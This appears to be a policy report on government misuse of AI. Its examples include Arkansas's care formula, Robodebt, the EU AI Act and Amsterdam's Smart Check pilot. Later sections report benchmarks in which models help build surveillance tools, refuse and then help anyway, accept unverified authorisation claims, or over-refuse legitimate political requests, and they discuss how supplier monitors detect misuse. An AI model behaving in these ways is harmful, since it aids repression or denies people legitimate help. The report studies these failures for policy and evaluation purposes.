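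Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, were among those who sued the state in federal court, where Judge D. P. Marshall heard their case in 2016. A three-day trial led the state to give recipients better information about their cuts. The litigation also exposed the errors affecting more than 19% of beneficiaries, which complaints alone had failed to do.

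In May 2018 a state judge, Wendell Griffen, barred Arkansas from using the formula. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, he ruled that the state had not given the public adequate notice before adopting it, which is a separate issue from the formula's accuracy. A federal official then told the state that it could not go back to letting nurses set hours at their discretion. The lawyer credits press coverage with forcing the state to correct the errors, and the legislature eventually told officials to abandon the system.

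An appeal is much less useful if nobody can inspect the formula behind the decision. In about 2011, Idaho introduced a formula to set Medicaid funding for the care of people with developmental disabilities, and some people's funds fell by as much as 42%. The state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. According to a lawyer for the recipients, the officials who heard appeals said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the result.

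A woman who gets 30 hours of care can't see whether a correct formula would have given her 40, so she needs someone who can check. Brant Fries, a Michigan professor who works on such assessment systems, doesn't think people need to understand them. "My washing machine isn't simple," he told the reporter. But anyone can see whether a washing machine has cleaned the clothes. Fries also criticized Arkansas, which had ignored his advice to protect existing recipients or adjust their care gradually.

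### Does a careless agency want the right answer?

The errors do not explain most of the cuts in Arkansas. If 19% of the 8,000 recipients were affected, that is about 1,500 people. Even if every error had led to a cut, some 2,500 of the 4,000 people facing cuts would have faced them because of a formula that was working as the state intended. (The two figures come from different sources, so this is a rough estimate.)

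*Calculated Need*, a study by the American advocacy group Upturn, argues that eligibility algorithms for home care are "political and budgetary tools" for controlling access to care, and that states do not design them to meet people's needs. If that is right, a state may be content with an error that saves money. Robodebt's officials and the Dutch tax office were also under pressure to recover as much money as possible.

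Arkansas's next steps support Upturn's view. A second account by the same lawyer, also called *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, says that a replacement system found 30% of people on the programme ineligible for any care, and that many lost their care before they could appeal. The lawyer's team had told the state more than 20 times that this was illegal. The state responded in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that the criteria had not changed, nurses made the final decision and people could appeal. But the right to appeal is little help to someone who can't get out of bed if their carer has already stopped visiting.

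If the lawyer's account is accurate, officials were negligent at first but later knew, at least, that they were denying people a hearing. Warnings work well when a mistake costs the agency money or embarrasses it, but someone may have to force the agency to heed them when the mistake saves money.

### Who can stop a deliberate misuser?

The premise about deliberate misusers is true of a whole institution bent on repression, but many misusers are individuals whose employers would stop them if they knew. *The Risks of Public Safety AI*, a guide from the Policing Project at New York University, describes an officer who used number plate readers to track his estranged wife. A police department can catch an officer doing this by logging each search and asking for a case number. If the chief ordered the tracking, the log would only show that officers obeyed.

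Usually only an outsider can stop a deployer that won't restrain itself, and this applies to carelessness as well as deliberate misuse. A court exposed the faults in Arkansas, and Deanna Amato's test case led the Australian government to concede that Robodebt was unlawful.

A useful way to divide safeguards is by whether they rely on the deployer's goodwill. Impact assessments and staff training do, so they help mainly against carelessness. Courts, bans and limits on data can work against both carelessness and deliberate misuse because they do not depend on goodwill. An agency still needs assessments and training, because a court usually acts after people have been hurt, whereas a conscientious official can refuse to buy a bad system before it hurts anyone.

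### Bans and duties in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, contains safeguards of both kinds. Article 5 bans some practices outright. The act allows "high-risk" systems, which include many used in welfare, policing and the courts, but imposes duties on their developers, which it calls providers, and on their deployers.

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the act, sets out the bans. They cover building face recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet, and using people's faces or bodies to infer their religion or political opinions. Police may not predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. They may use live face recognition in public places only to find certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent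 threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. They must get approval for each use in advance from a court or independent authority or, in an emergency, request it within 24 hours.

If these rules had applied in Russia, no judge could have approved a live search of the metro for Nikolay Glukhin, the Moscow protester who carried a cardboard figure. But police first identified him from pictures on Telegram. The act treats a search of existing pictures as high-risk and does not ban it, because it is not "real-time".

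Most of the bans apply regardless of what the deployer intended. The newest one, on fake intimate images of real people, sets different standards for developers and deployers. A developer breaks it by releasing a system meant to produce such images, or, under a standard close to negligence, one that foreseeably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making such images. This difference seems fair, because a developer can add a safeguard that protects everyone, while a user who gets such an image by accident had little control over it.

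For high-risk systems, the main duties fall into four articles:

- Article 9 requires the developer to look for risks, test the system and reduce the risks it finds, throughout the system's life.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, overrule it and stay alert to automation bias.
- Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, monitor the system and give oversight to trained staff with the authority to act.
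- Article 27 requires public bodies, among others, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use.

An Article 27 assessment covers who might be affected, how the system could harm them and what the deployer will do if harm occurs. The deployer must notify a regulator of the results but does not need the regulator's approval. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the article sets a minimum, so a member state could demand more of its own agencies. A good first step would be to require approval for the riskiest systems, which would make the assessment useful even when the agency does not want to learn from it.

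### What counts as foreseeable misuse

Under Article 9, the developer must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the act defines as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. This includes much of what this report calls carelessness. For example, a detective who treats a list of lookalikes as an identification is misusing the software under this definition, even if he only wants to catch a thief.

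The definition also leaves out some of the worst deliberate misuse. If a ministry commissions software to find dissidents, that is the software's intended purpose, so the duty to foresee misuse would not cover it, though some of the bans in Article 5 might still apply.

In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann reads the act as requiring developers to anticipate such misuse and apply state-of-the-art measures against it. The duty covers only risks that a developer can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, and under Recital 65 developers need not give a system extra training to deal with foreseeable misuse. Within those limits, the developer of a face search could still hide the percentage that officers mistake for a probability, or return no name when the picture is too poor. Both changes would help a careless detective avoid mistakes,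 but they would do little to stop a police force that wanted to frighten protesters.

### Two gaps and a delay

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever uses them. This exemption removes the act's protection where deliberate misuse is most likely, though national constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply. It exists because member states have kept national security under their own control. Police could not claim the exemption for cameras that they also use to catch shoplifters, because that use would not be exclusively for national security. But a government could build a separate system for "extremists" and argue that it falls outside the act. China justified its platform in Xinjiang as a defence against terrorism.

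The act's other gap is simple software. The act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its recitals exclude programs that only carry out rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging would almost certainly fall outside it, and the Arkansas formula might too. An agency can do enormous damage with simple division, so a law on careless deployment should depend on the decision being automated, not on how complex the software is.

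The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, except those on fake intimate images and child sexual abuse material, which took effect on 2 December 2026. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) gives the new dates.

| Systems | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, including those for welfare, policing and courts | 2 December 2027 |
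| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that were already on the market or in use | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

The EU's ban on live face recognition is in force, but it delayed most of its rules against careless deployment, explaining that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. A benefits agency that introduces a bad scoring system in 2026 could have until 2030 to comply. Data protection and discrimination laws apply in the meantime, and they were enough for the Dutch regulator to fine the tax office.

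### American federal rules

American federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget in April 2025. It calls a use of AI "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them, train operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate and seek feedback from users and the public. They had a year to adopt these practices or stop using the systems.

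The memorandum's list is close to the EU's, but enforcement is very different. Each agency decides which of its systems are high-impact, and its own chief AI officer can waive a requirement by giving written reasons. Agencies must report waivers to the White House, but no independent regulator can fine them. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and a president can withdraw it without Congress's approval. It binds only federal agencies, so it would not have applied to Arkansas.

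The Department of Homeland Security's 2025 AI inventory shows the weakness of self-policing. It listed Mobile Fortify, a phone app that immigration officers use to scan faces, as both high-impact and deployed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had not yet finished the app's impact assessment, although the memorandum requires one before deployment. The one-year deadline had not passed, so the agency may have thought it had time, but an assessment finished after officers start using the app is too late to inform the decision to deploy it.

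The memorandum is a good checklist for an agency that wants to do well, and it may work faster than a regulator. But because agencies judge their own compliance, it is a weaker safeguard against an agency under orders to make as many arrests as possible.

### What each safeguard can do

An impact assessment is cheap, but it can easily become mere paperwork, because an agency that has already signed the contract will look for reasons to continue. Critics would have something definite to check if the agency published the assessment before the purchase and stated in it which result would make the agency stop, such as more than one wrong decision in 20.

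Training and human review help when reviewers have independent evidence and the time to use it. But Hoffmann cites research in which people who knew more about AI sometimes distrusted its advice too much and made worse decisions. The EU used to require deployers to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", but since July 2026 deployers need only take measures to support its development. Training is not a safeguard when staff have orders to repress people, because it only makes them more efficient at it.

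Limits on data restrict what an agency can do, whatever its intentions. The Policing Project reports that Virginia's state police used number plate readers in 2008 to record people attending political rallies, and that some police forces have passed surveillance data to immigration authorities in breach of local law. Nobody can misuse a record that the police never made or have already deleted. But records can also clear people. Bank records freed Angela Lipps, and fortnightly pay data would have prevented Robodebt's false debts. A short retention period is often a reasonable compromise, as long as it gives a wrongly accused person time to request the evidence.

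Courts and auditors can examine an unwilling agency, but they depend on what it hands over. Australia's Ombudsman cleared Robodebt after officials had misled the investigation. The amended AI Act lets equality bodies and other rights authorities obtain documents through the regulator, but this helps only if the documents are accurate. An auditor who can run test cases through the system, or draw a random sample of decisions and recheck them, relies much less on what the agency says.

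Liability gives an agency a financial reason to be careful if enough victims recover their losses. Suppose an audit costs €400,000 and would prevent 1,000 wrong decisions, each costing the victim €1,000. The audit would prevent €1 million of harm. But if only one victim in five sues and wins, the agency expects to pay €200,000 in compensation, so it saves money by skipping the audit. The audit would save the agency money only if more than 40% of victims would recover their losses. Class actions, legal aid and automatic refunds all raise that share.

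A negligence rule suits careless deployment, because victims need only show that the agency failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their loss. It can also help people who suspect deliberate misuse but cannot prove it. Requiring proof of intent benefits officials who leave no records, which is another reason not to require it in ordinary compensation claims.

Fines are poorly suited to governments. The AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. But a ministry has no turnover, and each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined. When they are fined, the money mostly moves from one public account to another, so an order to switch the system off would deter a determined minister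 more.

| Safeguard | What it acts on | Where it fails against carelessness | Where it fails against deliberate misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | The decision to adopt a system | The agency has already made up its mind | The agency wants the harm it predicts |
| Trained human review | Single results | Reviewers lack time or other evidence | Reviewers follow orders or quotas |
| Notice and appeal | Single decisions | People cannot see the formula or afford a lawyer | The state acts in secret or controls the courts |
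| Limits on data | What the agency can know | Deletion removes evidence that could correct a mistake | The government changes or breaks the limits |
| Outright bans | Whole uses | Simple software often falls outside them | The government exempts itself |
| Courts and auditors | The agency's conduct | They arrive late | They lack independence or honest records |
| Liability | Budgets and careers | Too few victims sue | Taxpayers pay, and intent is hard to prove |

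### When protection on one path adds danger on the other

To check whether its system wrongly flags one ethnic group more often than another, an agency must know or estimate who belongs to each group. Yet a list of citizens by ethnicity or religion would also help a government persecute them. The AI Act used to let only developers of high-risk systems process such sensitive data to check for bias. The 2026 amendments extended this permission to deployers and to developers of other systems.

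An agency may use sensitive data to check for bias only if it cannot do the check with other data. Nobody may pass the sensitive data to other parties, and the agency must delete it once it has corrected the bias. When the change was still a proposal, Europe's data protection authorities asked that the practice be allowed only where strictly necessary and within clear limits, the National Law Review reported. The legal conditions protect people well from a careless agency. A later government could repeal them, but it could not recover data the agency had already deleted.

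Agencies can also limit the danger by recording ethnicity for only a sample of people. Suppose a system wrongly flags 10% of honest applicants from one group and 5% from another. By a standard statistical calculation, a random sample of about 430 honest applicants from each group would reveal the difference roughly four times out of five. The agency would then need the ethnicity of a thousand or so people, not of the whole country. Better still, a separate statistics office could hold those answers and send back only the error rates. Collecting no ethnicity data would protect people better against persecution, but it would make discrimination like that of the Dutch tax office much harder to prove.

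Close supervision of staff involves a similar conflict. Arkansas wanted to limit nurses' discretion because it feared favouritism, and consistent rules do protect people from a biased official. But supervision as close as the Xinjiang police app's also stops officers from quietly protecting people. An agency can reduce this danger if it records why staff overrule a system but doesn't penalise those who do so often. It can then check the records for favouritism, and its staff can still refuse to do something cruel.

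### Should some uses be illegal whatever the intent?

In *A Line in the Sand*, Adler, Antoine and Varshney call for a moratorium on any AI in criminal justice that would affect people's liberty or carry a substantial risk of harm. Two of them work at the Center for Justice Innovation, an American non-profit, and the third works at IBM. The moratorium would rule out using AI to decide whom to detain before trial. Case managers could still use AI to summarise files or suggest housing and services, after testing it on realistic cases.

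Such a ban is easier to enforce than a rule based on intent, because an inspector can see whether a court uses a risk score or a city has live face recognition, but may need years to discover why. A ban also protects people if a system's purpose changes. If a careful government installs a camera network to find missing children, a less careful successor could redirect it by changing the watch list.

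One argument against bans is that they deny the technology to people it would have helped. Live face recognition could find an abducted child, and a good risk score might persuade a nervous judge to release someone. Without the score, the judge would still have to guess at the risk. Bans also depend heavily on their wording. The AI Act forbids predicting crime "solely" from profiling or personality traits, so a police force may be able to avoid the ban by adding another kind of evidence. A government determined to repress people can also repeal the law, although a public repeal would at least alert its opponents.

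A ban makes most sense where a small change would turn a useful system into a repressive one and the harm would be hard to undo. Live face recognition in public places meets both conditions, because an officer can change the watch list in seconds. The EU's exceptions for kidnappings and imminent attacks are defensible if courts actually refuse weak requests. Software that checks benefit claims is a poor candidate for a ban, because the state has to check claims somehow and can correct a wrong decision if it keeps paying the claimant until the appeal is over.

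## Evaluations for each path

An agency that is allowed to check benefit claims with software still has to find out whether the software works. Robodebt's program calculated correctly but still produced false debts, so an evaluator should first check whether the software's data can answer the agency's question. She can take closed cases where the truth is known, such as claims with payslips attached, and see whether anyone could have reached the right answer from that data. She then needs error rates on real cases, counted separately for each group the system might treat worse. She also has to measure what staff decide after seeing the output, because they may misread correct results or catch the system's mistakes.

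The best way to measure the combined result is to randomly assign incoming cases either to staff who see the software's output or to staff who don't. Experienced colleagues then recheck a sample from both groups, including people nobody flagged, without knowing which group each case came from.

Many agencies don't test their models for bias. Amsterdam did far more than Rotterdam or France's social security agency, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its welfare fraud model singled out vulnerable groups, and the French agency had never audited its model for bias.

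### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators. The investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from a city adviser in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

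In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's initial review. Officials wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases they investigated, and avoid bias. They projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

The developers chose an *explainable boosting machine*, a machine learning model whose workings are fairly easy to inspect. It used 15 pieces of data about each applicant, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid data such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity. If an application scored above 0.56, the model flagged it for investigation.

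The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. City staff had labelled each case as worth investigating or not, and the city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. The label was a proxy, and any prejudice in the old decisions could pass into the model. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally picked out only about 7% of people.

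### The first bias and its correction

The city had to choose a definition of fairness because a score usually can't satisfy every definition at once, as the dispute over COMPAS showed. Lighthouse calculated several measures of fairness for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
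| Wrongly flagged, among people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fared worse on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That aim was sensible, but the choice made the problem look smaller. By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but among people with nothing to investigate, they were 70% more likely to be flagged.

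For the first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

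The developers tried to correct the model by reweighting the past cases in its training data. They gave more weight to Western applicants whose cases had merited investigation and to non-Western applicants whose cases had not, and less weight to the other cases. The difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

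As a side effect, the correction widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong, and it made the model less fair to full-time parents. The city's bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, but a 15-member council of benefit recipients and their advocates objected. The council persuaded the city to drop some of the data it had planned to use, including age. In March 2022 it said the experiment should end, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women.

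### The live pilot

The city went ahead with a pilot in 2023 and ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. Lighthouse says the pilot ran from June to August, while *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, gives April to July. According to the entry, one enforcement officer checked each flag, a second investigated, and an employee from another department made the final decision. The city trained its staff and gave them instructions meant to counter automation bias.

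Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It was biased again, but in the other direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

The extra flags probably arose because a smaller share of applications was worth investigating than in the training data, where half were. Suppose a model catches 70% of the applications worth investigating and wrongly flags 25% of the rest. If half of all applications are worth investigating, 74% of its flags are right, but if only 7% are, that falls to 17%. Lighthouse thinks the city set the threshold too low and could easily have raised it.

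The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose the 1,600 applicants were half men and half women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A 22% gap would mean it also wrongly flagged about 98 of the women. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in six. A pilot of this size can reveal a model that flags far too many people, but it may be too small to measure bias reliably.

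Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. His team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. Instead, Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for the city, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### What the pilot was worth

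Smart Check failed, but Amsterdam deployed it carefully. The city first tested the model where mistakes could not hurt applicants, compared it with its own staff, let journalists examine it, and stopped when the results were bad. An agency is careful if it addresses the risks it can foresee, even if the system turns out not to work.

The pilot had faults too. Lighthouse reports that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, which would have kept the city from making the most informative comparison, between the model and the caseworkers on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center, however, reports that a human also reviewed each application. City councillors learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start.

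Still, half a million euros was a small price for finding these problems before the model had screened every applicant for years. The corrected model had looked ready in earlier tests. But a pilot is useful only if the agency is prepared to stop. Robodebt also had a pilot, and the scheme went ahead even though the results pointed to large numbers of inaccurate debts. An agency can make stopping easier by writing down beforehand which results would end the project.

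Amsterdam then went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had also found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". He has a point, because the city had measured a bias in its ordinary work and had no comparable plan to correct it. The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times.

De Zwart raises a more basic objection when he asks why the city doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. No pilot of Smart Check could have answered that, because a pilot could only compare ways of choosing whom to investigate.

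### When better accuracy serves repression

An evaluator who measures error rates normally assumes that finding the right people is good. But suppose a government wants to find its peaceful critics, who number 10,000 in a population of 1,000,000. Its first system identifies 70% of them and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. An improved system identifies 95% and wrongly flags 0.2%.

| | First system | Improved system |
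|---|---|---|
| Critics flagged | 7,000 | 9,500 |
| Other people flagged | 19,800 | 1,980 |
| Everyone flagged | 26,800 | 11,480 |
| Share of flags that are critics | 26% | 83% |
| People classified correctly | 97.7% | 99.8% |

The improved system would be better in every row if the 10,000 were people committing benefit fraud. But if a government is using it to find its critics, only 500 of them would escape notice instead of 3,000.

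The improved system's list is less than half as long and includes 17,820 fewer people who are not critics. That would be a real benefit if the police treated everyone on the list alike, but they usually have limited time and cells. If they could detain 5,000 people, chosen at random from the list, they would catch about 1,300 critics with the first system and about 4,100 with the improved one.

Testing for equal error rates across ethnic groups would not help the critics either, and a well-run pilot would help the police correct the system's faults. Only the evaluation's judgment about the question could protect the critics, because a public body has no legitimate reason to compile a list of peaceful critics.

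### Plausibility, performance and observed use

In a test for misuse, a high score on the harmful task is a bad result. *The PPOu Framework*, a 2024 paper by Goldstein and Sastry, divides the evidence about malicious use into three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use. According to a brief from CSET, where Goldstein works, a plausibility test establishes whether a system can do something at all, and a performance test measures how well it does it. Observed use is evidence that people use the system that way.

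To test whether a language model could help a security agency profile activists, a tester could invent an activist, write a few hundred social media posts for her and ask the model to work out where she lives. If the model succeeds even once, the misuse is plausible.

To test performance, Hoffmann recommends measuring a model's *marginal utility*, or how much it adds to existing ways of doing the task. For example, two teams of analysts could profile the same invented activists, one with the model and the other with a search engine and ordinary software. If both teams need a day for each profile, the model adds little, but if the team with the model needs only an hour, an agency with the same staff can watch many more people.

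Anthropic calls this difference *uplift* and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. One example from observed use is Lakana 360, a surveillance platform in Mali that one consultant built. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes Claude as the "engineering workforce" behind the platform. The uplift was probably large, but nobody has measured how long the consultant would have needed without Claude, or how many engineers he would have had to hire.

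A supplier also needs to know whether its model refuses harmful requests, and whether anyone would notice the misuse if it didn't.

### How often do models refuse?

*The Dictatorship Eval* (Hall, March 2026) tested five leading models on 138 scenarios, such as building a mass surveillance system or using customer data to find a company's critics. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

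By contrast, all five models complied almost every time when Hall asked for a routine change to software that was itself plainly repressive. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database without raising concerns about its purpose. In a rare refusal, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to improve code for identifying dissidents. Much of the work on a real surveillance system consists of small technical jobs like these, so a model's answers to direct requests are a poor guide to how much help a state could get from it.

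By July 2026 the test had grown to cover 20 models and nine levels of difficulty, with 103 scenarios held back from publication. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* reproduces the scores. Claude Fable 5 and Muse Spark 1.1 scored highest, resisting 91.3% of requests, while DeepSeek V3.2 resisted 1% and Llama 4 Maverick none. Refusal depends on more than ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 80.6% on a standard coding test, but Gemini resisted 53.4% of the requests and DeepSeek only 11.7%.

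Claude's scores need some caution because, according to Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, Anthropic now uses Hall's test to train its models as well as to evaluate them. Training on such scenarios may make a model safer, but it also makes the test less informative about other kinds of requests. Hall wants more scenarios that developers cannot see in advance.

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) reports a much less reassuring result for direct requests. Between March and May 2026, the free version of ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plainly worded, surveillance-related requests. It helped with six of seven requests about physical infrastructure such as camera networks, but only two of seven about automated surveillance with little human involvement.

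The two tests don't necessarily contradict each other. Hall's direct requests were openly authoritarian, while Hussain's included technical jobs that a legitimate customer might also want, such as a multi-camera facial recognition system. The tests may also have used different models, since OpenAI does not disclose which version its public website uses. Hussain did not design the requests as a representative sample, so 60% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general.

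Counting refusals can also mislead, because a response that begins with a refusal might still contain help. When Hussain asked about an AI tool for suppressing protests, ChatGPT said it could not help identify or suppress dissidents, then described how such a system would do it. Anyone who read only the first sentence would have recorded a refusal. Hussain checked all the responses by hand and compared the results with automated judges' labels. GPT-5's labels matched the human labels 92.7% of the time when its instructions included a warning that a refusal might still contain help, and 84.5% without the warning.

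### When refusal helps the censor

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test of only harmful requests, but it would be useless to a journalist investigating the police. Some refusals even follow the wishes of repressive governments.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political requests that differed only in the country named. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse requests about China than requests about a foreign or fictional place. They were especially likely to refuse to help people organise, even for peaceful activity in support of the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese censorship, which found that censors worry more about collective action than about criticism. Liu and colleagues caution that they cannot tell whether regulation, training data or something else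 caused the pattern.

Models from elsewhere may have a milder form of the problem. In the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), models asked to write flyers and poems criticising governments refused an average of 14% of requests about permissive countries and 34% of those about restrictive ones. People under the most repressive governments may therefore get the least help in criticising them. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models also routinely refuse to help people get around rules, even when the rules are deeply unjust or imposed by an illegitimate authority.

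A misuse test should include both requests that would serve repression and similar-looking requests from people with good reasons. Suppose one model refuses 95 of 100 repressive requests and 40 of 100 legitimate ones, while another refuses 90 of the repressive requests and 5 of the legitimate ones. The first model scores better if the tester reports only the results for repressive requests, but the second is probably better for most purposes.

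Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports both kinds of test. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It was also more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. This matters for state surveillance because an officer can easily tell a model that a judge has approved his request.

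### Would anyone notice?

Threat reports show that suppliers catch some misuse, but not how much they miss. A supplier could find out by setting up test accounts that simulate a surveillance project over several weeks. It would record how many test accounts its monitors caught, how quickly they caught them, and how many innocent accounts they flagged.

If the monitors caught 30 of 50 planted accounts, their detection rate would be 60%. If they had also banned 60 real accounts, that rate would suggest about 100 in total, 40 of them undetected. The estimate would be too low if real agencies hide better than the testers, which seems likely. It would also leave out misuse of models that customers run on their own computers.

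### What a test cannot show about the deployer

A face recognition system gets the same test score whether the buyer wants to find kidnapped children or protesters. The evaluator can measure how accurately the system matches faces, but not whom the buyer will put on the watch list or what officers will do to the people it finds.

Hall sees a similar limit in tests of language models, and expects that the head of an AI company or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's safeguards. For example, the head of a company can have the model changed, and a test of the public version would not reveal the change.

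Evaluators have to judge a deployer by its conduct. They can ask who may add names to a watch list, whether anyone outside the agency checks those names, and what happened the last time a system went wrong. Amsterdam's decision to stop its Smart Check pilot is better evidence of the city's good faith than any of the system's error rates.

### What incident reports add

Incident reports can cover a system's whole life, not just the few months of a pilot, and can reveal harms that testers did not think to look for. Hoffmann wants governments to make reporting mandatory, partly to collect details of the systems involved. A useful report would identify the software, its version and its settings, and describe what staff saw and how they responded.

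Hoffmann finds that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, since many incidents involve simple systems that do a single job. Misuse testers who examine only the most powerful language models would miss simple systems such as the benefit checker and the care formula.

Incident reports are more useful for comparing risks when the agency also publishes how often it uses the system. Ten wrongful arrests in 1,000 face searches is a rate 100 times higher than ten in 100,000. Some harms never produce an incident to report, such as when people are too frightened to attend a protest.

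Reporting duties also work badly when a state intends the harm, because it will not report itself and its victims may be afraid to. Threat reports from language model suppliers partly fill this gap, but they can be hard to interpret. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic found no misuse of its most powerful models, the Fable and Mythos classes, apart from one case of *distillation*, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model. The safeguards on those models may have worked, people seeking to misuse them may have found weaker models good enough, or Anthropic may have missed the misuse.

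When an agency is careless, the dates on the reports can matter as much as their contents. If it confirms 40 false debts in March and is still sending the same letters in September, its own files show that it was at least reckless.

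## Export rules for each path

A government can block a company from exporting an AI system before the system hurts anyone abroad, whereas an incident report comes after the harm. Governments have long restricted exports of *dual-use* items, which have both civilian and military uses. The seller applies for a licence, and officials decide whether to allow the sale.

Export officials mainly consider the *end use*, meaning what the buyer will do with the product. This makes export control an obvious tool against deliberate misuse. It does much less to prevent careless deployment, because a welfare ministry that buys a flawed formula has no malicious purpose for officials to discover.

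### How officials decide on a licence

In 2023 Poland licensed the export of phone interception systems to Rwanda, a sale described in Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026). Officials who receive such an application have to consider:

- the item, which determines whether the company needs a licence at all (interception systems are on the EU's control list, so it did)
- the destination, including how its government treats critics
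- the buyer, since a mobile phone company and a secret police force in the same country pose different risks
- the declared end use, and whether it is believable
- what the exporter knows about the sale, which matters most for products that are not on the list

The Polish ministry told Human Rights Watch that its review involved several agencies and found no risk that the systems would be used to violate human rights. That finding is hard to reconcile with Rwandan authorities' use of Pegasus, spyware that takes over a person's phone, against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017. But the published data do not identify the buyer, and Polish officials may have had reassuring information about it.

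European law leaves officials a lot of discretion. They must "take into account" common EU rules from 2008, which tell member states to refuse a licence if there is a "clear risk" that the buyer will use the item for internal repression. Human Rights Watch thinks a duty to consider a country's record is too weak to stop dangerous sales.

### Europe's definition of a surveillance tool

The main EU law is Regulation 2021/821, in force since September 2021. It defines a cyber-surveillance item as a dual-use product "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" by gathering or analysing data from computer or communication networks. Six kinds of these items are on the control list, including phone interception systems, tools for planting spyware and devices that extract data from locked phones. The list follows the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement among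 42 governments, so a new kind of tool can be on sale for years before the governments agree to add it.

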